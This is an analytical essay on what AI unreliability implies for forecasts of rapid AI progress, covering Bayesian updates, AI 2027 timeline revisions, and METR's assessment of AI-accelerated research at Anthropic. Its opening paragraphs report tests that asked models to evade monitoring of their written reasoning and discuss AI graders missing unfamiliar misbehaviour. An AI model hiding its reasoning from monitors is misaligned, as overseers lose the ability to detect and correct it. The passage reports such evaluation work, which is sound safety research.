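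OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the models to evade monitoring, though Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. OpenAI also reports that Astra misbehaves much less than its predecessor on several tests, but any result that relies on reading a model's reasoning is somewhat less certain when that reasoning is harder to monitor.

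Anyone who doubts capability claims because AI is unreliable should also doubt safety claims that depend on AI graders. Developers can measure how much misbehaviour a grader catches by mixing in transcripts that people have already judged. This works well for kinds of misbehaviour people have seen before, but it can't measure how often the grader misses kinds that nobody thought to include.

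## What unreliability says about risk forecasts

Most of the AI catastrophes people fear involve models that don't exist yet. Today's failures matter to those fears mainly as evidence of how good models will be in the next few years, and people who have seen the same failures disagree widely about that.

### Who expects what

Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about general intelligence, expects unreliability to last. Looking back on 2025, he wrote that language models still weren't reliable, and that many people would agree that scaling (training ever larger models on more data) had reached diminishing returns. He predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He has more hope for other methods, such as neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit rules of older AI.

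Other critics object mostly to how people read the evidence. They regard announcements of new models as advertising to customers and investors. They also point out that few benchmark designers have checked whether a high score predicts success at the work the benchmark stands for. On this view, rising scores alone can't support a forecast that superintelligent AI will take over. Their opponents answer that the critics examine good news about AI much more strictly than bad news, and that companies rarely advertise a product by describing how dangerous it is. They also say that people have often wrongly announced fundamental limits of language models, and they ask what result would change the critics' minds.

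The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI companies automate their own programming and then their research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Forecasts like this rely heavily on extending trends. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) says this method works surprisingly well, but warns that forecasters tend to extend whatever is easiest to measure, such as computing power or the length of programming tasks AI can complete. Neither measure directly shows how close AI is to doing AI research.

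Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), two of whom worked on the Princeton reliability study, hold a third view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to arrive more slowly, only as fast as people and organisations can change. They disagree with people who think superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, among whom they include many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also disagree with people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. In medicine, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are slow and ask how to speed them up. They still take the risks seriously, and think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm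 and recover from it.

### What today's failures can distinguish

Evidence favours one view over another only if it is more likely under that view. *AI 2027* predicted that the agents of 2025 would be "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable" (Lifland and Kokotajlo, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). Marcus also expected agents to be unreliable that year. Both were right, so the agents' failures in 2025 can't settle which of them is right about 2027.

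Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence on the fast view / probability on the slow view)

Suppose that on the fast view, AI will be able to do most office work within about three years, and that on the slow view it will take at least ten. Someone starts out thinking the two views are equally likely. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

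| Evidence | Probability on the fast view | Probability on the slow view | Odds on the fast view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 to 1 |
| Agents fail most office projects today | 90% | 95% | 0.95 to 1 |
| Their success rate rises sixfold in under nine months | 50% | 20% | 2.4 to 1 |

The failures lower the chance of the fast view only from 50% to 49%, because this level of failure was expected under both views. The rise in reliability then increases it to 70%, because such a quick rise was less likely under the slow view.

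The sixfold rise is the increase in the automation rate on freelance projects, from 2.5% to 15.8%. Some of it came from better tools and an AI critic, which someone who holds the slow view could also have predicted. If the rise had a 35% chance under the slow view instead of 20%, the final odds would be only 1.4 to 1. The rise also started from a very low base, with agents going from six successful projects out of 240 to 38. Another sixfold rise would take them to 228, so the rate can't keep multiplying like this for long.

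The same failures would be much stronger evidence against the fast view later on, so critics who think today's failures refute it may be drawing that conclusion too early. The fast view predicts that agents will no longer fail most office projects by the end of 2029. Suppose the chance that they still do by then is 20% under the fast view and 90% under the slow view. If agents were still failing most projects at the end of 2029, the odds would fall from 2.4 to 1 in favour of the fast view to about 1.9 to 1 against it.

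Evidence about how reliably AI does office work doesn't establish the probability of a catastrophe. Someone could be sure that office agents will soon be excellent and still think the danger is small because developers will learn to control them. Someone else could expect office agents to improve slowly and still worry about hacking, which doesn't require an agent that can do office work.

### How past forecasts turned out

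The people who sell agents were too optimistic about 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Marc Benioff of Salesforce expected a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Newport concludes in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that none of this happened. His example is ChatGPT Agent, which spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had been making too many such predictions and that "the Decade of the Agent" would be more accurate.

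Altman did write "may", and programming was an exception. By September 2025 Anthropic's programming agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. The optimists' mistake was to assume that the same skill would soon carry over to other office work.

Newport proposes that people stop reacting to predictions and respond only to what AI can do now. That works for harms people can deal with as they appear. But some defenses, such as replacing the cryptography in banking systems, take years to prepare, and it is too late to begin them once AI has the ability they guard against.

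Marcus marked his own 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 and counted 16 as correct. The main ones, that AGI would not arrive and that agents would not become reliable, were clearly correct. But a forecast that something dramatic won't happen this year is usually right, even when the event is fairly likely in the long run. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, someone who always said "not this year" would have a 59% chance of being right five years in a row. If the yearly chance were 1%, it would be 95%. Five correct forecasts therefore favour the lower figure by only 1.6 to 1, and someone who always makes this forecast is certain to be wrong in the year AGI arrives, when being right matters most. Marcus did not expect to do as well in 2026, because he thought the field had become more realistic and open to new methods.

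Forecasts of permanent limits have done worse than forecasts for a single year. Marcus told Newport that the technology behind the agents of 2025 would never be able to deliver what companies had promised. A forecast of "never" is hard to refute, but agents have since become much better at operating ordinary software while still relying on language models. Some forecasts by people who were not critics of AI were also too slow. Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might arrive in 2050, and it arrived in 2026. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient than AI at its games.

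The predictions in *AI 2027* have been wrong in both directions. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It also predicted OpenAI revenue of $18 billion a year, slightly below the actual rate of about $20 billion. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. With more data, they raised that estimate to about 75% in July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90%.

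Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead also changed their forecasts of when an automated coder will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028 in April, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's August median was January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070. The three forecasters share a model and discuss the same evidence, but their medians still differed by more than two years.

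Some of that movement comes from a judgment about reliability. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. In April he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months. No one has measured how long a task an automated coder must be able to finish, so forecasters have to guess.

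In August the three moved towards a different method that relies on how much faster AI makes programmers. They assume that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times:

months until an automated coder = 5 × log₂(19 / (speed-up today − 1))

The resulting date depends heavily on whose estimate of today's speed-up is used. The first and last dates below come from putting other estimates into Kokotajlo's formula.

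| Speed-up in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Date of an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from METR's trial with programmers | Spring 2030 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's own estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey in April | September 2027 |

METR's first trial found that programmers believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so a forecast based on staff surveys may come out too early. In May, METR (2026) made a similar criticism of an earlier Anthropic survey, which it thought provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Kokotajlo replies that exaggeration matters less than it seems if staff always exaggerate to the same degree, because their answers would still show how fast the speed-up is growing. That is a good point about the five months, but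 the formula also needs a starting value.

Traders in Manifold's market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* were at least forecasting a number that would be published, the best official score on the freelance projects by the end of 2026. In February, when the best agents scored about 4%, the traders put the chance of a final score below 10% at only 6%, and the chance of 20% or more at about three quarters. Their median was around 30%. The July result of 15.8% was therefore unsurprising given their forecast, and if anything was low for the middle of the year. The market was small and used play money, and newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 could still raise the final score. But it is a useful check on the Bayesian example, because these traders would have put the chance of a sixfold rise well above 50%.

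### The long wait for driverless cars

In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile course through the Mojave Desert in a race organised by the American military's research agency. Google started its own driverless car project in 2009, and by the mid-2010s several carmakers were promising driverless cars by about 2020. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Years later, most city residents still had no access to a driverless taxi.

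The desert demonstration was genuine, but years of delays followed. Someone who expected driverless taxis everywhere by 2010 would have been badly wrong, but so would someone who decided in 2018, after years of missed deadlines, that the technology would never be safe enough. Kapoor and colleagues now describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers had.

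Measuring reliability at this level takes hundreds of millions of miles. Human drivers in the United States have slightly more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have about three in 270 million. Even if self-driving cars covered that distance without killing anyone, this would not be convincing evidence that they are better than people at avoiding deaths. Injuries are more common, so injury rates can be compared after fewer miles.

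Supporters of the slow view like this history, and it is a good guide for work that has to be right every time. A car can't make ten attempts at a junction and keep the best one. It also has to cope with rare events that don't occur in a desert race, and Newport adds that Waymo has to map each city, which is slow and expensive. A software agent needs no city map or factory, so the physical part of the delay may not apply. An attacker who can retry in private also avoids most of the reliability problem. Driverless cars are therefore better evidence about when companies will trust an agent with the payroll than about when criminals will find one useful.

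### When AI speeds up AI research

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge an exception to their account of slow change. Narayanan (2026) said in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the account holds unless there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. AI companies face few of the barriers that slow adoption elsewhere. If their models made their research much faster, those models could improve a great deal while agents were still failing at ordinary office work.

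The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, and took no payment. METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

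| Analysis | Recent speed of progress, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

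Faster progress could have causes other than AI, such as more computing power or better management. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that growth in computing power does not explain the faster progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It sees no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

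Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public estimate also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, on which AI has improved most.

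Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research made progress sound slower than its private account did, which is evidence against the idea that companies always exaggerate. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

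On this occasion, however, Anthropic had an unusual incentive to prefer a number below two, because its safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for investors that it had met the threshold, and said it based this more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed. Anyone who discounts a company's claims therefore needs to work out whether the company had an incentive to overstate or understate.

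By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. It finds that AI has automated some parts of the work but that people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

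*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the following month the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible. The newspaper describes self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, and AI could do a lot of that without making the whole process much shorter. Google's use of AI may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. But an interview is weaker evidence than an assessment with defined measures, so the October finding deserves more weight until Google publishes another assessment.

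### How unreliable models could speed up research

Researchers can discard a model's failed ideas when a program can test them, for example by measuring whether a change makes training faster. Other parts of AI research require judgment, such as choosing what to study and interpreting a surprising result. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of work. When they had leading agents conduct open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

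The tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole job gets. Suppose that half of a researcher's work is easy to check and AI does it ten times faster, while the other half takes as long as before. The work then takes 55% of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. If AI did the first half instantly, the researcher would still be only twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic's researchers must be going much faster than that. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence. Her argument runs as follows. Progress comes partly from more computing power for training and partly from better methods. If better methods alone are to double overall progress, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers'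 labour and computing power for experiments, and Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

speed of finding better methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, research needs four to nine times the labour to go two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so Cotra estimates that researchers' work must speed up about ten times, which she compares to every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

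A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the office tests. If more than a tenth of a researcher's work took as long as before, the researcher could not be ten times as fast, however quickly AI did everything else. Yet in Epoch AI's tests, models had trouble designing experiments and interpreting results, which are a substantial part of research. Anthropic's unreleased models may be considerably better, or its researchers may have changed how they work, running many experiments where they once thought hard about a few. Cotra's argument can also be reversed. If a tenfold speed-up seems implausible, then AI probably accounts for less of the doubling than METR guesses, or progress hasn't doubled. The staff's figure of twelve times doesn't settle the question, because METR's reasons for distrusting earlier surveys apply to it too.

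The *AI 2027* group accepted METR's estimate and changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts reality five months ahead of their scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it with no human researchers than keep the world's best human team without it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and call for an urgent pause or slowdown.

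They support this with several extrapolations, most of which point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Nearly all of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would move several dates at once, which makes their agreement less reassuring. METR would not be surprised if progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, and most of the reason for the new forecast would disappear. The group says its analysis of why its August model failed is highly preliminary.

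Unlike earlier forecasts of AGI, the new forecast will soon be testable. If the fast view is right, agents should begin to produce open-ended research that experts accept. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly with newer models. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rated how far AI has automated each one, from 0 (no use) to 5 (little or no human involvement). A rise from 2 to 4 on the tasks that require judgment would be better evidence about self-improvement than another record on a programming benchmark.

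Likewise, some office failures reveal more about this route than others. ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes on a drop-down menu, but this has almost no bearing on whether AI can speed up AI research, because researchers don't need it to fill in forms. GPT-6 Astra's mistake in Epoch's pilot experiment is very relevant, because it presented the effects of its own token limit as a key finding. A company that let such a model choose its next thousand experiments could spend huge sums on computing power to follow up results that weren't real.
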